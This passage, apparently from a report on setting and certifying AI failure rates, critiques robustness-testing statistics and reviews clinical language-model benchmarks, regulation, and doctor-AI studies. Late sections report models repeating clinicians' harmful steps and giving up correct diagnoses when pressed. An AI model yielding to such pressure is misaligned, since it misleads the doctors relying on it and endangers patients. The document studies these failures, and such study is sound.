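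The second tool, *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023), extends the measurement from one image to a whole class. It draws a sample of images from the class, discards those the network gets wrong, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, which also determined the size of the runway-sign test, to bound how far the average may be from its true value.

The proposed certificate was tested on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, using 100 images per class. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, and the tolerance was five percentage points. The reported chance that the error for ships exceeds this tolerance is less than 0.16%, and the chances for the other classes are lower.

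Those chances depend on the questionable assumption that every score lies within five standard deviations of the average. Without it, scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, and for 100 images Hoeffding's inequality gives 2e^(−2 × 100 × 0.05²), or 1.2. This bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The assumption makes the number much smaller, and the paper justifies it with a normal distribution, but robustness scores are unlikely to follow one. In Levy and Katz's data, for instance, the scores for trucks average 99.39% with a standard deviation of 4.26 points. No score can exceed 100%, so most must be close to it, while the few that matter most for safety are far lower.

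### The emergency-braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their procedure with a network that detects pedestrians for a car's automatic emergency brake. They borrow aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, and divide it among three kinds of disturbance: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. The rule is

> Σ (exposure weight × probability of failure under that disturbance) ≤ 10⁻⁹

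The exposure weight is how often the car meets the disturbance. Noise is always present, so its weight is 1. The proposal describes the weight for glare as high and the weight for scratches as low, but gives no values. Suppose glare is present 1% of the time and scratches 0.1%, and each disturbance gets a third of the budget. The network may then fail with a probability of 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ under glare, 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ with a scratched lens and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ under noise.

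The example gives no sample size, failure rate or certificate for a real network. RoMA also gives a probability per varied image, while the limit is per hour, and Levy and Perl don't convert one into the other. They call the case a proof of concept and leave testing on a real system to future work. But they also write that it validates the method's statistical properties under industrially realistic conditions, which an example without measurements can't do.

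The target also needs a better justification. An emergency brake usually acts when the driver has failed to brake. If it misses a pedestrian, the outcome is often no worse than without the system, so a brake that worked 99 times in 100 could still save many lives. Hard, needless braking on a motorway, however, creates a new danger and needs its own limit. A single figure taken from aviation could rule out a useful brake without limiting needless braking.

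(Article 15 wouldn't apply directly to this brake anyway. Cars have their own approval rules, which only have to take the Act's requirements into account.)

### From one per cent to one in a billion

Levy and Perl's main evidence for the test's precision comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compared RoMA with an algorithm that calculates the exact share of inputs on which a network fails. The two agreed to within one percentage point, but the exact algorithm finished only on six small artificial networks. It ran out of time on every collision-avoidance network, although Levy and Perl describe the agreement as a result for small networks such as those used in aircraft collision avoidance.

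Those six networks fail on between 10.6% and 95.4% of inputs. An error of one percentage point is tolerable at those rates, but it is 10,000 times a target of 10⁻⁶ and ten million times a target of 10⁻⁹. A certificate should contain an upper bound, but RoMA's estimate was below the true failure rate for four of the six networks, even though failures were common. For the most reliable network, it gave 9.6% instead of 10.6%.

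For rare failures, the result depends almost entirely on the fitted curve. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point six standard deviations above the average, but the highest of 1,000 samples is typically only a little over three above it, so the test has no data from the region being estimated. If one variation in 100,000 triggers a confident mistake for some unrelated reason, such as a particular pattern of pixels, 99% of tests with 1,000 variations will not include such a variation. The curve could then indicate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ when the true rate is 10,000 times higher.

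Levy and Katz argue that their check for normality prevents the method from treating any other distribution as normal. But a check run on 1,000 samples can only detect departures from normality that show up in those samples. Levy and Perl acknowledge more openly that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, in which case the score would be "artificially inflated, falsely certifying an unsafe system".

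Averaging over many images doesn't solve this. Levy and Perl note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a target of 10⁻⁹ requires at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, the formula from the runway-sign case gives 2.6 × 10¹⁸ images. Testing a million images a second would take about 84,000 years. Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is conservative and could keep safe models off the market. Counting failures directly is far more efficient for rare events, but by the same reasoning as the rule of three, it would still take 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure.

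### When the curve doesn't fit

The normal distribution is often a poor fit even where there are data. In Levy and Katz's experiments, fewer than 13% of images produced normally distributed confidences before the transformation. After it, the method gave a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. A class average that leaves out the images without a result may be too favourable, because the network may perform worse on them.

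The same problem occurs with language models. Levy and colleagues tested two versions of a small model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the model's confidences were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the distribution was not normal even after the transformation.

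Levy and Perl reply that the estimates were still close. For typing errors, sampling gave robustness scores of 94.44% and 93.94%, and an exhaustive check of every possible single-letter error gave 94.61% and 93.84%. This agreement is reassuring for failure rates of about 6%, but it isn't evidence about rare failures. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee is lost without a normal distribution. In that case, they suggest that the developer either check every input, which is feasible only for small domains, or redefine the domain until a normal curve fits, for example by testing similar words instead of typing errors.

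The second alternative undermines the first stage, in which the authority is supposed to choose the domain according to the inputs the system will receive in use. People will make typing errors even if those errors complicate the statistics. Levy and Perl require the certificate to flag the parts of the domain it leaves out, and they accept that high-risk uses may need full coverage. An accurate certificate for this model would therefore have to explicitly exclude typing errors, which most users make.

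### The errors the test leaves out

Before testing robustness, gRoMA discards every image the network gets wrong, so even a perfect measurement of robustness would not give the system's failure rate. The network in the *gRoMA* experiment misclassified 6.3% of its ordinary test images, but the highest failure rate that Levy and colleagues reported for it was 0.48%. For the emergency brake, the test would leave out every pedestrian the network fails to detect in a clear image.

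Levy and Perl state that their certificate doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs, fairness or deliberate attacks, and they suggest a monitor that switches the car to a safe manoeuvre when conditions leave the certified domain. None of this helps with familiar images that the network simply gets wrong. A developer could add ordinary errors to the calculation:

> total failure rate ≈ share of inputs misclassified + share classified correctly × failure rate under variation

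With the photograph network's worst class score, this gives 6.3% + 93.7% × 0.48%, or about 6.7%. Most of that total comes from ordinary errors, which must be measured on a representative test set. RoMA is still useful for comparing models or finding weak classes. For example, Levy and Katz found that one network was more than four times as likely to fail on cats as on trucks. They suggest that a traffic-sign detector could have to meet a stricter limit for stop signs than for parking signs.

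### Who should set the number

Levy and Perl's argument for a public limit on failure rates doesn't depend on their test. Every system in use has some failure rate that somebody has in effect accepted. At present that is usually the developer, whose choice may be hidden in a training objective or a cut-off score. Levy and Perl compare a public limit to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some people will still die on the road. Regulators and the people affected could challenge the limit before the system goes into use, and anyone who retested the system could show if it exceeded the limit. A public limit would also put responsibility on developers instead of on users and human overseers, who tend to trust automated decisions too much.

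They would have domain regulators and developers define the input domain together, but would not let engineers or the developer choose the acceptable failure rate. After a public debate, bodies such as ISO and EUROCAE would turn the agreed rates into standards. This division of work makes sense because, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe, European standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements.

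The main difficulty is setting the acceptable failure rate. Levy and Perl admit that uses such as emergency triage have no accident record and no consensus on acceptable failure, so that consensus would have to come from the debate. A public limit could also protect developers more than the public. They suggest that courts might use a certified failure rate as a benchmark. If the test underestimates the true rate, an injured person could face a company whose official certificate is wrong.

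Setting limits for each use is compatible with Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' objection to uniform thresholds, provided that each kind of error has its own limit. An authority could require, for example, that a mole-checking app miss no more than 5% of melanomas. A developer could demonstrate this at 95% confidence if the app found every melanoma in a representative sample of 59 confirmed cases. The authority would also have to limit false alarms, because otherwise an app that flagged every mole would pass.

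## Language models advising on clinical cases: how often and how badly they err

When it advises a doctor about a patient, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) can make many more kinds of mistakes than a mole-checking app. It can recommend dozens of tests, drugs and follow-up steps, and the harm from a mistake can range from a wasted afternoon to a patient's death.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to grade each possible error by the harm it could cause. Their benchmark, NOHARM, which they expanded in 2026, estimates how often a model's errors are dangerous, which most benchmarks do not. But it measures potential harm, not actual harm.

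### How specialists graded the advice

The cases come from electronic consultations, in which a generalist writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the patient's record. Wu and colleagues selected 100 of 4,356 such exchanges at Stanford Health Care, ten from each of ten specialties. They changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. For each case, specialists then chose ten alterations, such as an extra item in the medical history, that should not change the right advice. The 100 cases and their 1,000 variants make up the benchmark's 1,100 items.

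The team asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions on each case and merged the replies into a list of 4,249 possible actions. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9, giving 12,747 ratings. The scale combines the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity with an established method of weighing expected benefit against expected harm. A model should recommend actions rated 7 to 9 and avoid those rated 1 to 3. Leaving out an action rated 9 is a severe error of omission, and recommending one rated 1 is a severe error of commission. Errors are moderate for actions rated 8 or 2 and mild for those rated 7 or 3. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors agreed that it was.

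In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and protective drugs. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

The doctors' three ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. Language models compare each answer with the list of actions, and their verdicts agreed with doctors' at least as closely as doctors agreed with each other.

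### Severe errors, omissions and doing nothing

Wu and colleagues report results for 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice contained at least one potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no statistically significant differences among them.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues therefore included an imaginary adviser that never recommends anything, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. This adviser can err only by omission, so leaving out some action would be a severe error in 37% of cases. If omissions accounted for 80% of the worst model's severe cases, that model left out a critical action in about half of the cases that needed one.

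Every system did better than doing nothing, so even advice with frequent errors can be better than none. But without AI, a patient still gets the doctor's own plan, and often a specialist's reply later. The 37% is therefore a weak baseline, and Wu and colleagues' trial with physicians on the same cases provides a better one.

An omission in the benchmark may also matter less than its grade suggests. The grading often counts an action as missing if the answer implies it without stating it, and many omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may provide without a reminder. Wu and colleagues accept that such omissions are errors only if the doctor treats the answer as complete. However, omissions are harder for a doctor to catch than bad recommendations, because an incomplete answer looks complete.

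The omission rate also depends on the prompt. Prompting for complete advice improved the general models' scores but lowered those of the clinical tools, which probably already have their own instructions.

### What the severity weights mean

The main NOHARM score combines precision and recall, with weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe harm. Suppose a case calls for seven actions, and the harm from omitting them is severe for one, moderate for two and mild for four. The weights total 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. A model that recommends everything except the severe one covers six of the seven actions, or 86%, but its weighted recall is only 20/44, or 45%. A model that omits only the four mild ones covers 43% of the actions but has a weighted recall of 40/44, or 91%.

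The weighted score is better for comparing models, but it doesn't measure expected harm. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because small changes to them hardly affected the models' ranking. They did not ask doctors or patients whether one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones. Anyone setting a failure-rate target should therefore use the separate rate of severe errors instead of the weighted score.

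### Reworded cases and the size of the sample

Every model did worse on the variants, although the right advice was the same. The clinical tools' performance fell less than that of the general models. Doctors describe similar patients in different ways, so a test that uses only one description of each case may overestimate how well a model will do in a clinic.

The 1,100 items provide about as much statistical evidence as 120 to 180 independent cases, because results for different versions of the same case have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. With 150 independent cases, the best system's observed rate of 2.9% is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 7%. Even a perfect score would leave an upper confidence bound of about 2%, by the rule of three.

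### Accuracy and dangerous errors under six conditions

NOHARM gives each system the case and records its advice. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 publicly available models 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions, which differed in what the model received along with the question. A radiologist had marked the options that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if someone acted on them. An incorrect answer counted as a high-risk error if it was one of these options.

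The study also counts cases of dangerous overconfidence, in which a model consistently gives a harmful wrong answer. Wind and colleagues asked most models each question 20 times and measured how much the answers varied. For a question with four options, a model counts as consistent only if it gives the same answer at least 19 times.

The table gives averages over the 34 models. The fourth column shows high-risk errors divided by all wrong answers, which is the dangerous share in the basic conversion.

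| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk share of wrong answers | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% | 8.0% |
| A radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% | 1.6% |
| The explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% | 2.3% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% | 8.0% |
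| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% | 6.0% |

In standard retrieval, a search adds passages from the reference site Radiopaedia to the question. In agentic retrieval, an AI system breaks the question down, searches for evidence on each option and writes a report for the model to use.

On 200 questions, agentic retrieval led to about four more right answers per model, but also to one or two more high-risk errors and four or five more cases of dangerous overconfidence. Wind and colleagues call this the clearest example of accuracy improving while safety worsens, though the differences are small.

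Wind and colleagues give confidence intervals only for accuracy, and these largely overlap, at 70.5% to 81.4% for standard retrieval and 72.6% to 83.3% for agentic retrieval. They didn't test whether any of the differences were statistically significant. The overlap alone doesn't rule out a significant difference, because both conditions used the same questions and a paired comparison would be more precise. But on 200 questions, a single model's error rate near 10% has a standard error of about two percentage points, three times the difference in high-risk errors.

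The labels are another source of uncertainty. A second radiologist labelled every option without seeing the first radiologist's labels, and the two agreed on whether an option was high-risk only 59.8% of the time. The first had marked a third of the options as high-risk, so a reader who marked none would have agreed with the first 67% of the time.

The difference in high-risk errors is therefore too small to be meaningful. The difference in dangerous overconfidence is more likely to be real, but it depends on the same labels and only a few questions. The comparison supports only the weaker conclusion that a two-point gain in accuracy came with no visible gain in safety.

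Across all six conditions, accuracy is a better guide to safety than the study's title suggests. Between 40% and 47% of wrong answers were high-risk in each condition, so the conditions with far fewer errors also had far fewer dangerous ones. When given the radiologist's explanation, all 34 models became more accurate and made fewer high-risk errors. But the radiologist knew the right answer when writing it, so a real search system is unlikely to help as much.

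### Errors that models share

Fifteen of the 200 questions account for nearly half of the high-risk errors that the models made without outside help. On one of them, 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk answer. A model's failure rate in a real clinic would therefore depend heavily on how often patients had those conditions.

Taking a majority vote among several models helps less than it would if the models erred independently. When Wind and colleagues tested four groups of three models without outside evidence, all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer on an average of 5.9% of questions. If three models each erred independently on 20% of questions, all three would be wrong on only 0.8%. A shared wrong answer is a common-cause failure, and a doctor who sees three models agree has little reason to suspect it.

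NOHARM provides some evidence that using different models helps. Scores averaged 2.6 percentage points higher when one model reviewed another's advice than when a model reviewed its own, though the choice of final reviewer mattered more.

Inconsistent answers are also a poor warning sign of high-risk errors. Without outside evidence, models' consistency averaged 94.9% when they were right and 87.8% when they made a high-risk error, where 100% means giving the same answer every time. With agentic retrieval, the figures were 96.8% and 93.0%. Asking the same question again would therefore reveal few high-risk errors.

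### From potential harm per case to harm per year

Wu and colleagues warn that their rates describe a selected set of cases and are not rates of real clinical events. Adapting the basic conversion to consultations shows how much is missing:

> severe harms per year = consultations per year × share with a severe error × share of those errors that affect the patient's care × share of those that cause severe harm

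If doctors in a health service consulted an AI system 100,000 times a year, between 2,900 and 24,600 of those consultations would contain a potentially severe error at the NOHARM rates. If half of those errors affected the patient's care and a tenth of those caused severe harm, between 145 and 1,230 patients a year would be severely harmed.

The shares used here, half of errors affecting care and a tenth of those causing severe harm, are guesses. If 10% of errors affect care and 1% of those cause severe harm, the best system severely harms about three patients a year. If the shares are 90% and 30%, it severely harms about 780. Changing the guesses across this range changes the result by a factor of 270, while the best and worst systems differ by a factor of 8.5.

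Even the number of consultations is uncertain. Wu and colleagues cite an industry estimate that more than 100 million Americans received care in 2025 from a doctor who had used a clinical AI tool. The estimate doesn't measure how many of those patients' cases the doctors consulted the tool about.

The second factor should be the error rate for a clinic's actual mix of consultations. NOHARM contains ten cases from each specialty, regardless of how common that specialty's cases are, and includes only cases with enough detail and clinical significance. The paper describes its cases as generally low in urgency but puzzling, and warns that the results may not apply to hospital patients or straightforward visits.

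A model's measured failure rate can vary more than fourfold with the choice of questions. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had one model answer three sets of medical questions and used five language models to judge the harm its answers could cause. The judges flagged 2.9% of its answers about biomedical research as critical, compared with 13.4% of its answers to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The absolute rates are doubtful because no doctors judged the answers and one of the judges was the model that had written them, but both rates came from the same model and the same judges.

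Errors may also be more common where they matter most. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, found that six models' performance was 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios. The models date from mid-2025, and employees of the company that developed the top-scoring one helped write the paper. But if the pattern holds for current systems, multiplying an average error rate by the share of high-risk cases would underestimate harm.

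A model's error affects care only if the doctor follows a wrong recommendation or fails to order a test the model omitted. The rates at which doctors do these two things could be very different, so an analyst should estimate them separately. Omissions need particular attention because they make up most of the severe errors.

A severe rating means that an error could cause serious harm, not that it is likely to. Suppose one in 50 patients with a given set of symptoms has a dangerous disease, and a model fails to recommend the test for it. The omission may deserve the highest severity grade, but it can harm at most 2% of those patients through a missed diagnosis.

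Values for the last two factors have to come from services in use. Wu and colleagues cite two studies of this kind, one of AI decision support in primary care and one that compares an AI system's initial recommendations with doctors' final ones in virtual urgent care. The second kind of comparison could help estimate how often advice changes care. Wu and colleagues note that experts can judge harm by reviewing a sample of cases, but that such reviews can't reliably find rare, severe failures. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite another evaluation, in which doctors found 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions unsafe, though these percentages again don't measure how often patients were injured.

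If the health service set a limit of ten severe harms a year and kept the guesses of a half and a tenth, severe errors could occur in at most 0.2% of consultations. The best system's rate of 2.9% is about 15 times as high. Showing that a system met the 0.2% limit would take about 1,500 independent cases without a severe error, roughly ten times as many as NOHARM provides.

### Risk under the medical device standards

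Medical device manufacturers face a similar calculation under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. Like IEC 61508, it defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Manufacturers identify hazards, estimate the risk from each, and reduce any risks that are unacceptable. They must also show that the benefits of the intended use outweigh the remaining risk, and must keep collecting information once the device is on the market. NOHARM's severity grades would be useful in this process, but its error rates are not probabilities of harm.

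ISO's technical specification *Medical devices* (ISO/TS 24971-2, 2026) applies ISO 14971 to machine learning without changing its requirements. It covers risks from data, bias, training and testing. ISO separates the acceptance criteria for a device with machine learning from the criteria for acceptable risk. For example, a tumour detector might need a recall of 95% to pass its tests, but the manufacturer would still have to judge whether the harm from missing the other 5% of tumours was acceptable. ISO also wants manufacturers to set the acceptance criteria at the start of development, so that test results can't influence them.

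ISO excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI from the scope of the published specification. The maker of a medical device based on a language model would still have to estimate and judge its risks under ISO 14971, but without this specification's guidance on how to do so.

### The US regulator's position on generative AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not settled how to evaluate language models that advise on clinical cases. By September 2026, it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. General-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, and many companies limit their products to uses that don't require its approval, such as administrative work. Doctors can therefore consult a language model about a patient even though the FDA has never assessed the model's failure rate.

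In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper and invited comments until 19 October. On the web page for FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose any change of policy. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device makers, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

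The paper outlines a way to set stricter expectations for riskier devices. According to a summary by the law firm Katten (2026), these expectations would depend on how clinically significant a device's task is and how autonomously the device works. Clinical significance affects how much harm an error can do, and autonomy affects how likely someone is to catch the error before it does harm.

The FDA is considering an approach to evaluating devices before sale that it compares to how doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on benchmarks, and clinical evidence would then have to confirm the results. The agency reasons that a generative system may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. The comparison is helpful as long as the benchmark remains only the first step, since a medical student who passes an exam still has to practise under supervision.

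A benchmark used for approval would also give companies a reason to train their models on it. Wu and colleagues hope that tests like theirs will become part of regulatory clearance, and they keep 70% of their cases private. When they deliberately trained a small model on the public cases, it scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. None of the other systems in their study showed this gap.

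The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That monitoring could supply the missing values in the conversion if manufacturers had to record what the system advised, what the doctor did and what happened to the patient. Recording only the model's answers would just produce more error rates. The agency's TEMPO pilot programme already lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from the usual authorisation before sale. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Accepting more uncertainty before sale risks exposing the first patients to a system before anyone knows how often it harms people.

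## Physicians working with AI: the failure rate of the pair

A safety assessment may count the doctor who reads an AI system's advice as a protective layer, and multiply the system's error rate by the share of errors the doctor would miss. This calculation omits cases where the doctor overrules correct advice. It can also encourage analysts to test the doctor and the system separately, although both may tend to err on the same cases and each can influence the other.

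### Two ways to fail

Suppose the AI answers first and the doctor makes the final decision. Then

> failure rate of the pair = AI error rate × share of wrong answers the doctor accepts + (1 − AI error rate) × share of right answers the doctor overrides

If the AI errs in 5% of cases, and the doctor accepts a fifth of its wrong answers and overrides 2% of its right ones, accepted errors cause failures in 1% of cases and mistaken overrides cause failures in another 1.9%. The pair fails in 2.9% of cases, and counting only accepted errors would miss about two-thirds of these failures.

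Wrong overrides matter more as the AI improves. If its error rate falls to 1% and the doctor behaves as before, the pair fails in 2.2% of cases, more than twice as often as the AI would alone. At these rates, the doctor's review reduces failures only if the AI errs in more than about 2.4% of cases. As in the basic conversion, severe errors need a separate calculation.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, use a more general version for a radiologist who reads mammograms (breast X-rays) with computer prompts:

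> P(pair fails) = P(doctor fails, given that the AI is right) × P(AI is right) + P(doctor fails, given that the AI is wrong) × P(AI is wrong)

This also covers a doctor who rejects a wrong answer and replaces it with another wrong one. Both of the doctor's failure rates have to be measured on doctors using the tool, since its output may change how they read a scan.

### Why multiplying separate error rates is too optimistic

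Testing doctors and AI separately is cheaper, and for some arrangements it looks sufficient. If both examine every scan without seeing the other's answer, and either can raise the alarm, the pair misses a cancer only when both miss it. With independent misses, the rate would be the product of the two miss rates. Strigini and colleagues explain that working separately doesn't guarantee this, and they add a correction:

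> P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(doctor misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the AI tends to miss the same cases that doctors do. In the hypothetical example below, misses are independent within each row, so the doctor and the AI have no influence on each other.

| Cases | Share of all cases | Doctor misses | AI misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
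| Hard | 10% | 55% | 55% | 30.25% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 10% | 3.25% |

Multiplying the overall miss rates gives 1%, less than a third of the true figure. The error comes entirely from averaging over easy and hard cases. The covariance can also be negative, and then the pair misses fewer cases than the product of the miss rates predicts. Strigini and colleagues therefore point out that a tool especially good at finding the cancers doctors miss could be very useful even if it is much worse on most others.

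In practice, radiologists and AI models miss some of the same cancers. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar et al., 2024) tested two AI models on cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read each scan. In about a quarter of 729 cases, a later review found that the cancer had been visible at an earlier screening that both radiologists had passed as normal. The models detected 83% and 80% of these overlooked cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of the cancers that the reviewers classed as properly detected. Their miss rates were therefore about 1.6 times as high on the overlooked cancers.

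*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a smaller 2026 study of 95 cancers, also found differences. At least one human first reader missed 15 of the cancers, and the AI missed eight. Four of the 15 appeared on the scan as an asymmetry or a denser area, but none of the AI's eight did. These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions, and the pair's failure rate depends on how many of the eight were also among the 15.

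In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that, before adopting a model, each hospital use its own cases to measure how often the doctor and the model are both wrong. Doctors would record their diagnosis and plan before seeing the model's, and evaluators would count the cases that both got wrong. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor errs in 80, only the model errs in 60, and both err in 15. The doctor's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would err in about seven cases, so the 15 shared errors are 2.1 times the expected number.

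They suggest rejecting a model if the overlap is more than 1.2 times what independence predicts. An audit of 1,000 cases is too small to apply that limit. By their calculation, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits that size, and 60% of audits with 20,000 cases. A hospital could therefore detect a large overlap but would struggle to rule one out. BMW's engineers face the same difficulty with sensors that can fail together.

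### When the doctor follows the AI

Even a perfect audit of separate answers can't predict what happens once doctors see the AI's advice. Qazi and colleagues measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little scrutiny, in a randomized trial titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and check its output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

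Physicians given error-free advice named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18 percentage points. The physicians given flawed advice also scored 14 points lower on a broader measure of diagnostic reasoning.

These averages combine cases with good and bad advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, its error rate on the altered ones, where the AI was wrong, was about 38%, four times the 9.5% in the group with good advice. With an AI that errs in 10% of cases, the physician and the AI would both be wrong in 3.8% of cases, while multiplying 10% by 9.5% gives less than 1%.

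The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether these physicians would have done better on their own. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger than the average across all participants. The researchers created the errors in the advice, and doctors may find a model's own errors easier or harder to spot.

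Warning physicians about possible AI errors can help. In another randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, though the true effect could be as small as 1.4 points. Other models can probably recognise a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves, and if they all share a misconception, the light will be green even though the recommendation is wrong.

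### When the doctor leaves out good advice

The NOHARM trial found the opposite problem. Wu and colleagues gave 101 generalist physicians in the United States six cases each from the NOHARM benchmark. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources such as internet search, two with a chat interface to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The order varied so that practice would not favour one condition. The benchmark's automated grader scored the physicians' 606 management plans in the same way as the language models' advice.

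Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources alone. This is good evidence that AI help improves written plans. But the gains were modest, and assisted physicians still scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

Some physicians hardly used the AI. Those who did use it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more messages was not associated with a higher score. The gap between plans written with and without AI was larger than the gap between the assigned conditions. But physicians chose whether to use the AI, so differences in skill or case difficulty could explain part of the larger gap.

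In many cases, physicians left out an appropriate action that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's advice. Bad recommendations lower the score, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement. Physicians and the model evidently each included some appropriate actions that the other omitted.

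In the formula, each good suggestion that physicians left out counts as a wrong override, though the benchmark grades omissions strictly and may overstate the number. The trial's main measure, the severity-weighted score, shows that the pair improved. It doesn't give the share of assisted plans with a severe error, which a failure-rate target would need.

### When the AI follows the doctor

A hospital might reverse the order and have the AI check the doctor's plan. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested whether language models stay independent in that role. They used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models, with 20 runs per case. Each model first answered alone, then received the case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

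In one version, the clinician had missed the correct diagnosis and proposed harmful next steps of the kind an inexperienced doctor might suggest. Clinicians had graded each step's potential for harm on the World Health Organization's scale. The table shows the share of these harmful steps that the models repeated.

| Potential harm | Average, in at least one of 20 runs | Average, in more than half the runs | GPT-4o, in at least one run | Gemini 3 Pro (high reasoning), in at least one run |
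|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% | 87.9% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% | 90.2% | 31.1% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The figures for "at least one run" overstate the danger of a single consultation, because a model had 20 chances to repeat each step. The percentages imply that only 27 steps could have caused death, so that row is imprecise.

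Repeating a step isn't always copying, either. Compared with its answers alone, GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful steps rose by 34 percentage points after it saw the clinician's plan. For Gemini 3 Pro the increase was at most half a point, so it would have suggested nearly all of the harmful steps about as often without the clinician. GPT-4o's problem is mainly a loss of independence, while Gemini 3 Pro's is that it sometimes makes the same mistakes as an inexperienced doctor. A hospital that saw only the final answers could not tell these apart. (All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.)

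Suppose a doctor and a model each err in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If the model sees the doctor's plan and repeats 40% of the doctor's errors, both are wrong in at least 4%. The model's apparent agreement may also make the doctor more confident in a wrong plan.

A model that resists bad arguments may resist good ones too. GPT-4o always corrected its mistake when Lopez and colleagues argued for the correct diagnosis, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when they argued for a plausible wrong one. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave up a correct diagnosis 6% to 7% of the time, but accepted only 26% to 28% of valid corrections.

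One simple remedy is to keep only the steps that a model recommends in more than half of its runs. This reduced the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% and retained 73% of the helpful steps that an expert clinician had supplied. Telling the model that the clinician is unsure also helped, but did not reliably reduce GPT-5's repetition of the most dangerous steps.

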